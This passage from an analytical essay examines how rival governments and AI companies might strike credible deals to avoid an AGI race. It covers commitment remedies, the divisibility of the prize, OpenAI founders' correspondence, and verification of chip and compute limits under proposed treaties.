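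Fighting returns if one slice contains something like a mountain pass, which suddenly makes its owner much harder to beat. In Powell's version of the model, a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) in the odds of winning guarantees a fight. That is again 25 percentage points if war destroys 20 percent of the benefits. A breakthrough that let AI systems do most AI research could cause such a jump. The leader would break the deal just afterwards, when it no longer feared the laggard's return to the race and had almost nothing to lose. If both sides can see roughly when that moment will come, the expected end of the deal may also undo the earlier payments, starting with the last, as it does in Stafford and Trager's model.

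A company could instead write the promise into its legal charter. If the rivals are companies in the same country, a court can then order the winner to pay. The winner's owners could try to amend the charter when the payment falls due, but a clause requiring the beneficiaries' consent would prevent that. A government is harder to bind. It could forbid the payment on grounds of national security, and would probably lose few votes by doing so if the beneficiary were a foreign rival. A charter might therefore support a windfall clause between two American laboratories, but in a race between the United States and China it would bind the companies and not the governments.

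A third-party custodian could hold the payment until the race is over, which would stop the winner from refusing to pay and the laggard from taking the money and racing anyway. However, the leader can deposit only what it already owns, which is 10 in the invented example, and the laggard needs more than 20. The custodian, or any government that can put pressure on it, could also break the deal by freezing or returning the deposit. The temptation to do so is strongest after the victory and before the money is released, when the custodian has to choose between a powerful winner and a defeated laggard. A bank in a small neutral country would risk its reputation by siding with the winner, but it might risk more by refusing to.

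### Owning part of the rival

Shares avoid the shortage of money because a company can issue them now, even though their value depends on a prize nobody has won yet. Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that companies developing AGI sell shares to investors worldwide, including rival governments. In one version, a single American company, AGI Corp, builds the first AGI, and any one foreign country could own up to perhaps 20 percent of the company. Some shares would carry more votes, and countries might have to accept a common framework for responsible AI before their citizens could buy them. The American government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

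Under this scheme the rival already owns its share, so the winner has nothing to hand over. To cheat, the host government would have to confiscate property, which is more visible than failing to pay and could frighten other investors. Bostrom hopes that powerful people in the host country would also hold shares and would defend the property rights that protect their own wealth. But confiscating only the foreign shares could make domestic shareholders richer, in which case they would support foreign owners only if they feared that the government might take their shares next.

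Bostrom acknowledges that AGI companies may be more exposed to confiscation than today's defence contractors, because they could have enormous profits and few employees, and the public might blame them for mass unemployment. The United States also has procedures for blocking foreign investments in sensitive companies or removing the voting rights that come with them.

Shares are also a weak inducement to step aside because they keep some of their value if their owner races. Suppose the laggard in the example already owns 20 percent of the leader's company, the whole prize consists of profits, and the courts protect its shares. The laggard gets 20 if it steps aside and can expect 34 if it races. The 34 is made up of the 20 it could expect from racing without any shares, plus 14 from its shares, since the leader still wins 70 percent of the time. Shares alone would persuade the laggard to step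 aside only if it owned more than two thirds of the company, and the leader would not sell that much.

If the laggard forfeits its shares by racing, a stake of 25 percent is enough. The laggard gets 25 by stepping aside and 20 by racing, while the leader keeps 75 instead of 60. A third party could hold the shares and decide whether the laggard has raced. But the forfeiture clause would give the winner an excuse to cancel the shares by alleging a breach.

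Personal shareholdings could help with another problem that Powell describes. A faction in power may choose a war that harms its country if winning would help it stay in office. A government might also reject an AI deal that would benefit its country because conceding the race would bring the government down, and money paid to the national treasury wouldn't change that. Bostrom's plan would let members of a rival country's political and economic elite invest for themselves, so they would have something to lose from a race even if they were out of office.

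Bostrom says the chance to invest is certainly not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own AI projects. The American government might refuse to sell them the best systems, and dividends would not make up for lacking those systems. He thinks shared ownership could reduce the urgency or scale of rival projects, and might persuade rivals not to race if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

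### Machines that the other side can switch off

Bostrom also suggests that AGI Corp could put many of its data centres in other countries. If the United States broke its promises, those countries could seize them as a last resort. He mentions the possibility of a mechanism for disabling critical AI hardware remotely when a set number of key holders agree.

This remedy reduces the shift in power, whereas a charter or a deposit only penalises a winner for misusing its power. Fearon points to a precedent in European diplomacy called "compensation". States that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, so that the rivals had less reason to attack before the balance moved further against them. In the invented example, if the laggard could switch off chips that the winner still needs, at a cost to the winner of 30, the winner's promise to pay 25 would be credible.

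The leader could escape the deal by building spare capacity at home and copying its AI there. This would be expensive and slow, so the laggard is fairly safe while advanced AI needs vast numbers of chips that are hard to replace. The laggard is less safe if the AI helps the leader build new chip factories or get the same results from fewer chips. The host country could also break the deal by seizing the data centres early for its own AI project, or by threatening to switch them off unless it got better terms. It would lose the income and the leader's trust, but might think the chips were worth it.

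A switch can also create a reason to act first. The laggard wants to use it before the leader has moved its AI, and the leader wants to move its AI before the laggard uses the switch. Fearon and Powell both analyse first-strike advantages of this kind. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f*, and being attacked first lowers it by the same amount, no division of the benefits will restrain both states when

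$$2f(1-d) > d.$$

With *d* at 20 percent, peace breaks down once *f* is above 12.5 percentage points.

Giving the switch to several governments would make a sudden shutdown less likely. Suppose any three of five governments can turn off the hardware. The laggard can't turn it off alone, but the leader can prevent a shutdown by persuading or coercing three of the five to refuse. If two governments are enough, the leader has to win over four, but any two can then demand concessions by threatening a shutdown.

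### Intelsat and a jointly owned project

In a jointly owned project with divided control, no member would own all the machines or be able to run the system alone. Advocates often point to Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 with an interim agreement between the United States and other countries, mostly its allies. Members helped pay for the satellites, operated ground stations and shared the profits. Intelsat spread knowledge about ground stations widely but kept satellite launches under central control, partly because a country could convert launch sites for ballistic missiles. More than 60 governments and telecommunications companies eventually took part, and Intelsat remained an intergovernmental body until it was privatised in 2001.

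The United States was in the best position to break the arrangement, especially at first. It had launched its first communications satellite in 1958, seven years before the Soviet Union, and an American company might well have monopolised the business. But it would have gained little by driving its partners out. A satellite link from New York is useless without a ground station at the other end, so the Americans needed foreign cooperation for as long as the network ran. They also wanted the project to win them friends among developing countries during the Cold War. And communications satellites did not give the United States the power to overrun the other members. Intelsat's members therefore faced only a mild commitment problem.

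Intelsat also left out the main rival, the Soviet Union, which had a separate organisation with its allies called Intersputnik. Intelsat's members shared a commercial network, but its definitive agreement of 1971 prohibited military use of its satellites. Governments that wanted military satellites built them separately, so the part of the technology that mattered most for security stayed under national control.

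Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes a more favourable view. It describes Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. Other writers usually compare an AGI project to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory, but Forethought expects people to use AGI mainly for commerce. It concludes that an "Intelsat for AGI" would be a valuable complement to those models. The comparison is reasonable if AGI's effects on military power are gradual. But if AGI could quickly make one member stronger than all the others combined, Intelsat's history is weak evidence about whether that member would stay.

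In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill published a more detailed plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which he described as closer to work in progress than finished research. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban the training of frontier AI outside it. Votes would be based on investment, and the United States would hold 52 percent. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI development and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

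With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could win any decision that needed only a simple majority. Its partners would have to rely more on the plan's physical safeguards, which divide control over the computing power and the model weights among the members. If the United States seized the data centres on its own soil, it would still lack whatever its partners held. It would be most tempted to leave when it had learned enough to rebuild the missing parts, though rebuilding them would still take money and time. Dividing control more finely would increase both, but it would also make the project slower and easier for one member to obstruct.

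Any member might also leave with what it has learned. A reader who commented on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral project to stop the technology from spreading. This would help with the commitment problem in one way, because a member that knows how to build the system can retaliate if the leader cheats. But it would also make a renewed race closer and more dangerous. The founders in MacAskill's plan are all democracies, so China would be outside the project, and the founders would still need another way to persuade it not to race.

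### When the winner no longer needs anyone

Each remedy gives someone a reason to keep the deal, but some of those reasons disappear if the winner becomes strong enough to defy courts and other states with few consequences.

| Remedy | Who could break it, and when | What deters them if the lead is modest | What remains if the lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | The leader after a breakthrough, or the laggard after a payment | A renewed race, or the loss of later payments | Payments already made |
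| Company charter | The company or its government, when payment is due | Courts and lawsuits | Nothing |
| Deposit with a third party | The custodian or a government that can coerce it, before release | The custodian's reputation and local law | Very little |
| Shares in the rival | The host government, once profits are very large | Frightened investors and retaliation abroad | Whatever the host chooses to honour |
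| Chips abroad | The leader once it has replacements, or the host at any time | Lost computing power or income | Leverage until the leader replaces the chips |
| Joint project | The largest member, once it can finish alone | Loss of the partners' money, chips and expertise | Leverage until it rebuilds the missing parts |

A charter, a deposit or a shareholding works only if someone can enforce it against the winner, so all three depend on the lead staying modest. Even payments that the laggard has already received are safe only while it can defend its borders. The remedies that involve hardware and divided control have a better chance of working, because they can prevent any side from gaining decisive power. If they fail to prevent it, they become worthless too, though perhaps a little later.

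The sceptics are therefore right that no promise of payment can bind a winner that has become all-powerful, but a leader might still agree to limit its power beforehand. In the invented example, the leader can expect 60 from a race and up to 80 from a deal that both sides believe in, so it gains by making itself vulnerable while the laggard still has a real chance of winning. Once the leader is 95 percent likely to win, it can expect 85 from a race. A deal that requires it to give up 25 is then no longer worth making, though a smaller concession might be. The leader has to put its chips within the laggard's reach, or divide control of its project, before it becomes confident of victory.

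A deal also has to keep rivals in it. Powell notes that even an arrangement that works can fail because guarding it costs too much. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Rivals that must watch each other's data centres and keep their own AI projects in reserve would have similar expenses for as long as the deal lasted. Bostrom intends open global investment mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which he expects governance may need to change fundamentally.

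## How much of the prize can be shared or compensated

Even if a leader could bind itself to any promise it made, it would still need to offer something its rival would accept in place of winning. Money is the obvious candidate, and the usual objection is that much of the prize isn't money. This objection can mean that nobody can divide the prize, that the winner can't hand it over, or that no sum would make up for losing it. Each of these claims has different consequences for a deal.

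### Three meanings of a non-monetary prize

Fearon's example of a prize that is hard to divide is the throne of Spain, since a country has only one king at a time. A dispute over which prince would take the throne was the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War. The nearest equivalent in AI may be the final say over a single very powerful system, because the system can't carry out contradictory orders from two governments.

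Military experience is different because it comes in degrees but the winner can't transfer it. An army that has trained with advanced AI for three years has officers and routines that its rival lacks. The winner could send software and manuals, but not the three years of practice. Sharing a lead also destroys part of it. If a leader that is ten units ahead gives its rival five units of knowledge, its lead shrinks to five and the rival still has no lead.

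Even if the winner could pay an enormous sum, a government that expects defeat to end its independence may think no sum is enough, partly because it doubts that it would be free to spend the money.

Money can often deal with the first two problems. Fearon points out that states can in principle make any issue divisible if they can pay each other or link one dispute to another. For example, one side can take the object and pay the other for it. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Cash can also compensate the loser for experience that the winner can't transfer. Payment fails completely only when the loser wouldn't accept any price, or would accept only one that the winner can't afford.

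### Drawing lots and taking turns

Rivals can share an indivisible prize without money by drawing lots or taking turns. Fearon mentions both, and notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families instead of fighting. Two claimants could in theory have alternated on the Spanish throne, but this would have broken so many conventions that neither side could have defended it at home. Fearon suspects that domestic politics like this is usually the real obstacle to sharing, but he allows that an indivisible prize could in principle explain why rational states fight.

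Powell argues that a territory's indivisibility alone can't explain why two states fight over it. War is itself a lottery, and it destroys part of the territory's value, so both states would do better to draw lots with the same odds. Suppose one state would win a war with probability *p* and fighting would destroy a share *d* of the value. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to that state and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to its rival, while the draw is worth *p* and 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.2, the states can expect 0.56 and 0.24 from fighting, or 0.7 and 0.3 from drawing lots.

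Both should therefore prefer the draw, and Powell concludes that the difficulty is getting the loser to respect the result. He compares the draw to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but achieves little if the loser can still go to court.

An AI race fits this argument closely. Two governments could draw lots for the right to build AGI, at odds that match their chances in a race. But the loser of the draw would still have all its chips and researchers, whereas the loser of a war is usually unable to keep fighting. With the same numbers, a weaker side that lost the draw would get nothing by accepting the result and could still expect 0.24 from racing. The winner could offer it 0.25 to stay out, but only if the prize is divisible after all. If it isn't, something else has to make racing worse for the loser than accepting the result.

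Taking turns has a similar weakness. Two governments might direct a powerful system in alternate years, but whichever goes first could use its year to prevent the other from ever getting a turn. Rotation suits offices whose holders can't do much that is irreversible, but a government in control of a decisive AI system probably could.

If the rivals agree on their odds of winning, as Powell assumes, an indivisible prize is therefore not a separate reason to expect a race. In another of Fearon's examples, two states can divide $100 peacefully or fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each. If each is certain that it would win, each demands at least $80, and no division satisfies both. AI developers who all believe they are ahead would have the same trouble agreeing on the odds for a lottery.

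Rivals' own rhetoric can also make a prize seem indivisible. Powell cites research by Goddard, who argues that whether territory appears indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims while they bargain. Similarly, a president who has told voters that the country must win the AI race outright has made a sharing deal harder to accept, even if the technology could be shared.

### Wealth, power and the value of a share

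How much a deal can achieve depends on what the contestants want. In a hypothetical race between two contestants with equal chances, the winner ends up with wealth of 1,000 and the loser with 1. If they shared the total equally, each would have 500.5.

Suppose first that the value of wealth grows with its natural logarithm, so that every doubling is equally welcome. An equal split is worth ln 500.5, or about 6.2, to each contestant. Racing is worth

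$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1000 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1 \approx 3.5.$$

Each side prefers sharing to racing so strongly that it would give up the race for a guaranteed 32, about 3 percent of the total. Even a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would accept about 501, just over half.

Now suppose each side cares only about its share of power, and winning brings practically all of it. An equal split is worth 0.5 to each side, the same as an even chance of getting everything. The risk that made sharing attractive no longer matters, so the only gain from a deal is avoiding the danger and expense of racing. If the race has a 10 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, racing is worth 0.45 to each, and they can agree on any division between 45 and 55 percent. With the same risk of disaster, a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would demand at least 81 percent.

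Power may also bring increasing returns. A state with 70 percent of the power might be able to dictate terms and so get nearly everything it wants. One way to model this is to set value equal to the square of a contestant's share.

| What each contestant values | Equal split | Even-odds race without disaster | Smallest guaranteed share it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of wealth | 6.2 | 3.5 | 3% |
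| Share of power | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Square of its share of power | 0.25 | 0.5 | 71% |

Two contestants who each demand 71 percent of the prize can't agree on how to divide it. If the race carries the same 10 percent risk of disaster, each still demands 67 percent. Powell's lottery would be better for both than racing, because a safe draw is worth 0.5 to each and the race only 0.45. Powell makes this point about states that like gambling, and the lottery again requires the loser to accept the result.

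Contestants that seek wealth and those that seek power do not divide neatly into companies and governments. A second hundred billion dollars might change a founder's own life little, but shareholders who own small pieces of many companies may value each extra dollar almost equally. A company that serves those shareholders could treat money much as the power-seeking contestant treats power. It could then gain little from sharing beyond a safer race, although it could at least transfer the money.

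Contestants who want different things have more to trade. Suppose the first puts 80 percent of its weight on power and 20 percent on wealth, the second has the opposite priorities, and having all of both is worth 1 to each. A winner-take-all race with even odds is then worth 0.5 to each. If the first instead takes all the power and the second all the wealth, each gets 0.8. But the second must then trust the first not to take the wealth as well.

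### Wanting to win and fearing defeat

A government may race because it wants to dominate, or because it is afraid that its rival will. The enmity parameter in Armstrong and colleagues' model covers both, since it measures only how much worse losing is than winning. The difference appears when the contestants consider an outcome in which nobody has sole control. These invented values describe two contestants that would race equally hard:

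| | It wins alone | Nobody has sole control | Its rival wins alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious contestant | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Fearful contestant | 100 | 90 | 0 |

An even-odds race is worth 50 to either contestant. The fearful one would give up as much as 40 for an arrangement that denies everyone sole control. The ambitious one would have to be paid at least 30 to accept it. A fearful contestant could therefore pay an ambitious one between 30 and 40 to join, if both value money. Two fearful rivals need no payment, only an arrangement they trust. Two ambitious rivals would rather race, unless the race is dangerous enough to change their minds.

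The fearful contestant prefers the arrangement to racing even if it might collapse and leave the rival in sole control, as long as the chance of collapse is no more than 44 percent.

Paying the loser does little to ease its fear of the winner, because payment doesn't limit what the winner can do to it. A security guarantee, which is a promise not to attack or coerce the loser, requires little of the winner, but a decisive winner could also break it with few consequences. A veto over certain uses, such as military ones, offers more protection if the loser has some physical means of enforcing it, and it leaves the winner most of the commercial income. Shared control goes further still, because no side can run the system alone.

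Security also differs from a share of power because both sides can have more of it at once. Fearon describes the security dilemma, in which one state's arming to protect itself makes another less safe. Under the security formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, if a rival's capability counts 1.5 times as much as a country's own, two countries with capabilities of 10 each have a security of −5. With capabilities of 4 each, they have a security of −2. Both are safer with less AI, though their shares of power don't change.

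### What OpenAI's founders told each other

The best evidence about a developer's motives concerns OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit made its founders' private correspondence public. In the first message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, from May 2015, Sam Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later, he proposed that a foundation should own the technology and that the researchers should get shares in start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, so their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built.

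This design removed much of the financial prize, but the fear of a rival remained. In February 2016, Musk wrote that a victory for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the same email he told Greg Brockman, another founder, to do whatever it took to hire the best people. A laboratory driven by this fear would spend on talent much as one driven by profit would.

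By September 2017, the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a message to Musk and Altman from Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist. The two told Musk they would happily give up equity and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, to keep working with him. But they objected to a structure that could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship", and saw no sense in making it possible for Musk to create one.

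Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would not negotiate on their demand for an "ironclad agreement" against anyone having absolute control, according to an email quoted in PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. They were behaving like the fearful contestant in the example, offering to give up money and job security in exchange for a guarantee about control.

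Their email also contains evidence against this reading. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions. They hadn't pressed Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough. For a while, then, money did compensate them for a risk they later found unacceptable. They also told Altman that they couldn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and that his stated reasons had changed. A rival government would probably understand his motives no better than these close colleagues did.

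Accounts of Musk's motives differ. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) claims that he said he needed and deserved majority ownership, wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and demanded full control because he had suffered from lacking it before. According to AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth*, Musk testified in 2026 that he had wanted a "counterweight" to Google. Both accounts could be true. Someone who fears every concentration of power may accept shared control, but someone who trusts only himself may refuse it out of fear. He would look like the ambitious contestant in the table, and a veto would satisfy him no better.

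Both sides also chose their quotations to win a lawsuit. OpenAI complains that Musk's lawyers quoted his wish for an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" but left out his next words, about making it a type of for-profit corporation. OpenAI left gaps in its own selection too, though it included Brockman's private admission that "we want him out". A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't establish what any of the founders would have accepted in 2017.

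### What OpenAI has promised in public

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve safe and beneficial AGI. This suggests it could accept another developer winning the race, but it also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence over AGI's effects on society. A developer can sincerely hold both beliefs and still race as hard as any other until it is time to stand aside.

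The newer principles omit the promise to stand aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that either a few companies or people in general will hold the power of superintelligence, and he favours the latter. He also expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that he doesn't offer competing providers as an alternative. OpenAI could give everyone access and still be the central supplier, which would do little to reassure a competitor that fears OpenAI.

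OpenAI has often changed its stated purpose. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company eventually dropped the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, shows that the 2024 revision deleted nearly everything except one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. These changes suggest that a rival shouldn't rely on today's wording in a deal that has to last for years, though a shorter statement doesn't prove that the company cares less about safety.

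### What governments say they want

At the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Two countries can't both have that, so if the US government would actually insist on it, an equal division is impossible, and a deal would have to offer China something else in exchange for accepting second place.

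The US government's *AI Action Plan* website predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and security benefits. A winner could share some of the income and let others help write the standards, though sharing the security benefits would be harder. The site also lists an order to promote exports of American AI technology. The government is evidently willing to let other countries use American systems, but this kind of sharing can strengthen American dominance.

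The evidence about what China's leaders want is weaker. JPMorganChase describes China as emphasizing deployment. Taken at face value, that makes China resemble the contestant that mostly wants wealth, which could trade with a country that mostly wants power. But a government could also emphasize deployment because it expects industrial strength to bring military strength. An American bank's description of Chinese policy can't establish which motive China's leaders have, or what they would accept instead of winning.

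### What would reveal a contestant's price

Public strategies are poor evidence of the least a government or company would accept. A government that hopes for a large payment gains by insisting that nothing could compensate it, and one that wants to dominate gains by claiming that it only fears its rival. Public strategies also have to appeal to voters, investors or recruits.

Private letters are somewhat better evidence, especially when the writers admit something that reflects badly on them, as Sutskever and Brockman did about their equity. Letters can show that a motive was present and which terms people fought over, but not how much each motive mattered or whether it would last after success. Sutskever and Brockman, for example, feared that Musk would keep absolute control once AGI was near, whatever he intended in 2017.

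It is hard to infer a contestant's motive from how hard it races, because an ambitious contestant and a fearful one both lose 100 if the rival wins instead. Its choice between concrete offers would reveal more. One offer might provide a large sum of money but leave the winner in sole control. Another might provide no money but give each side a veto over the other's military uses of AI. A contestant that chooses the vetoes over the money probably fears defeat. One that demands a veto over its rival but refuses to give one in return probably wants to dominate, or trusts nobody but itself.

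The offers must also require a large enough sacrifice to matter. Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published, contain a rough test of this kind. He asked why Musk wouldn't risk his own money or give up on Mars if he really thought AGI would come first and change everything. The question is fair, but a refusal could also have meant that Musk thought this particular project would fail. For governments, the equivalent would be an offer to limit a valuable military use of their own AI in return for the same limit on a rival, repeated with different sums of money attached until one of them refused.

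## Whether cheating can be detected in time

A promise to limit military AI is worth little to a rival that can't check whether the other side is keeping it, and the same is true of any restraint that a country has paid for. These checks, called verification, have to catch enough violations, early enough, that cheating isn't worth the risk, but they don't have to catch every one.

### How likely detection has to be

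Suppose a country gains *G* by cheating if nobody notices and loses *K* if inspectors catch it, both compared with keeping the deal. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating changes its expected payoff by

$$(1-p)G - pK,$$

which is negative when

$$p > \frac{G}{G+K}.$$

With a *G* of 100 and a *K* of 20, inspectors have to catch a cheat at least 83 percent of the time. If the country also receives continuing benefits worth 40, which stop if inspectors catch it cheating, *K* rises to 60 and a detection rate of about 63 percent is enough. Payments and inspections can therefore partly replace each other.

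A large prize makes it harder to detect cheating reliably enough, or to put enough at stake, to deter it. If the prize, *G*, is 1,000 and the amount the country has at stake, *K*, stays at 60, the required detection rate is 94 percent. To lower that rate to 63 percent, the country would need to have 600 at stake.

The other side also has to detect cheating while it can still respond. A country that has already won the race may lose nothing when its cheating is discovered, so *p* is the chance of catching a cheater before it wins.

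### Finding the chips

The most detailed plan for such inspections comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead the halt. The treaty isn't a payment deal, but a country that paid its rival to hold back would need many of the same checks.

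Developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips to train the most capable models, so the draft starts with the chips. It requires each country to put every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared data centre within 120 days. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft bans new training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. For runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a banned run would be hard to hide in a group of chips below the size limit.

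Small groups of chips are much harder to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. For smaller sites, the draft relies on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and the domestic police. These might catch a company that hides chips from its government, but are less reliable if the government itself is hiding them.

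*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of mainly searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, which makes production easier to monitor. Developers are also getting better at splitting one training run among many sites, so a search for one enormous building could miss the run.

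Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. A less intrusive method would estimate each chip's approximate location from how quickly it responds to servers in known places. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and current chips probably aren't secure enough to stop a determined government from doing this.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

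A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the verified jobs account for nearly all the available chip time, too little remains for a forbidden training run.

By the draft's figures, inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a large data centre's work. A run at the forbidden limit takes about 280,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of two years on 16 H100s. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has nearly 88 million chip-hours a year, so such a run would use 0.3 percent of its annual capacity. Even if inspectors could verify 99 percent of the work, the remainder would be enough for three such runs.

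Limiting the connections between chips may therefore be more practical than accounting for every hour of their use. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but wouldn't have to see anyone's code.

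Internal use is harder to check. Running a finished model to help design the next one may look, from outside, much like running it to answer customers' questions. An unreleased system can give its developer a lead before rivals see it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Scher and Thiergart suggest locking a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring all activity there. Scher and colleagues would rather stop development before anyone trains a model that can do much AI research, because controlling its use would require more invasive checks. If negotiators reach a deal only after such models exist, they can't rely mainly on limits to training.

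The draft also restricts research, because better methods reduce the computing power that a forbidden model needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if 16 H100s need two years to train a model today, they would need about 27 days to train an equally capable one three years from now. To catch hidden research, governments would interview scientists, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would allow only approved methods in the larger training runs, since an unfamiliar method would suggest banned research.

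Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which makes interviewing them feasible. But a few scientists can work on an idea without using many chips, so research would probably be the easiest part of the agreement to break.

| What inspectors need to know | Proposed method | Readiness in 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether declared chips are still in place | Counts, cameras and visits | Usable once governments grant access |
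| Whether a country has hidden chips | Purchase records, intelligence and whistleblowers | Usable, but doubtful for small groups |
| Where chips are, without a visit | Signals from the chips | Two to five years for strong versions |
| Whether chips are training a large model together | Slow connections between groups | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Whether a log of work is honest | Rerunning a sample | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
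| Whether scientists are doing banned research | Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable, but coverage is uncertain |

Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods in their survey needed years of development, although inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on mechanisms for monitoring chips remotely. Existing methods would therefore support an agreement only if governments were willing to open their data centres to inspectors.

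### Which agreement gives a cheat the smallest head start

Some engineers hope to make the chips themselves enforce an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The device could report on the chip's work or block work that breaks the rules.

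Aarne and Petrie conclude that the first country to defect probably gets a smaller head start if chips only report forbidden work than if they block it. If one country secretly finds a way to disable the blocks, its rival's chips stay locked until the rival finds a way to unlock them. Under a reporting agreement, the rival can start racing as soon as it discovers the breach.

They say blocking would be better than reporting if a country could win, or do catastrophic damage, within hours of breaking the rules, because a report would come too late. They considered this implausible in 2025. Reporting also leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so the end of the agreement could set off a very fast race.

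A simple condition shows how much the head start matters. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, winning the race *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. If there is no catastrophe, the country that defects first wins with probability *q*. It has no reason to defect if

$$W(1-d)q < 1.$$

With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 percent, the agreement holds if *q* is below 74 percent. With *W* at 2, the limit falls to 56 percent, so even a slight advantage from moving first would break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie don't include side payments, but a payment that made the agreement worth 1.1 instead of 1 would raise those limits to 81 and 61 percent.

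(The paper also says that no head start can make defection worthwhile once *d* is above 1/*W*. Its own inequality gives 1 − 1/*W*, which is one third when *W* is 1.5.)

Inspectors would also have to check the devices for tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of one in every thousand. If a country has sabotaged 1,000 devices, the sample has a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, which is just enough to deter the country in the earlier example with 60 to lose. Deterring a country with only 20 to lose would take an 83 percent chance of detection, so it could sabotage about 1,800. For some purposes it would need far fewer, since a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

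A government could also claim to have lost chips that it had really moved to a secret site. One answer is to make each chip stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence. Chips reported lost would get no new licences, so hiding them would gain the government nothing. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down the chips the government still declared.

### How growing computing power wears an agreement out

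An inspection system that is fast enough when governments sign an agreement may be too slow two years later. In Gan's scenario, the follower's growing stock of chips cuts the time it needs to catch a paused leader over those two years from 12 months to 5.7 months, so inspectors have less than half as long to discover a breach.

Gan uses this shrinking window to work out when monitoring becomes too expensive. In the model, a country that cheats successfully gains 0.7 over keeping the pause, and one that is caught in time loses 1.5. The inspection condition therefore requires a 32 percent chance of detection. At first, monitoring that exposes a secret programme after 31 months on average provides that chance within the 12-month window. After two years of the pause, monitoring has to expose a programme about twice as fast.

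Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the deal. With Gan's chosen costs, the required spending exceeds that gain after 18.9 months, so the agreement can't last longer than that. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the longest the agreement can last falls from 18.9 months to 10.9.

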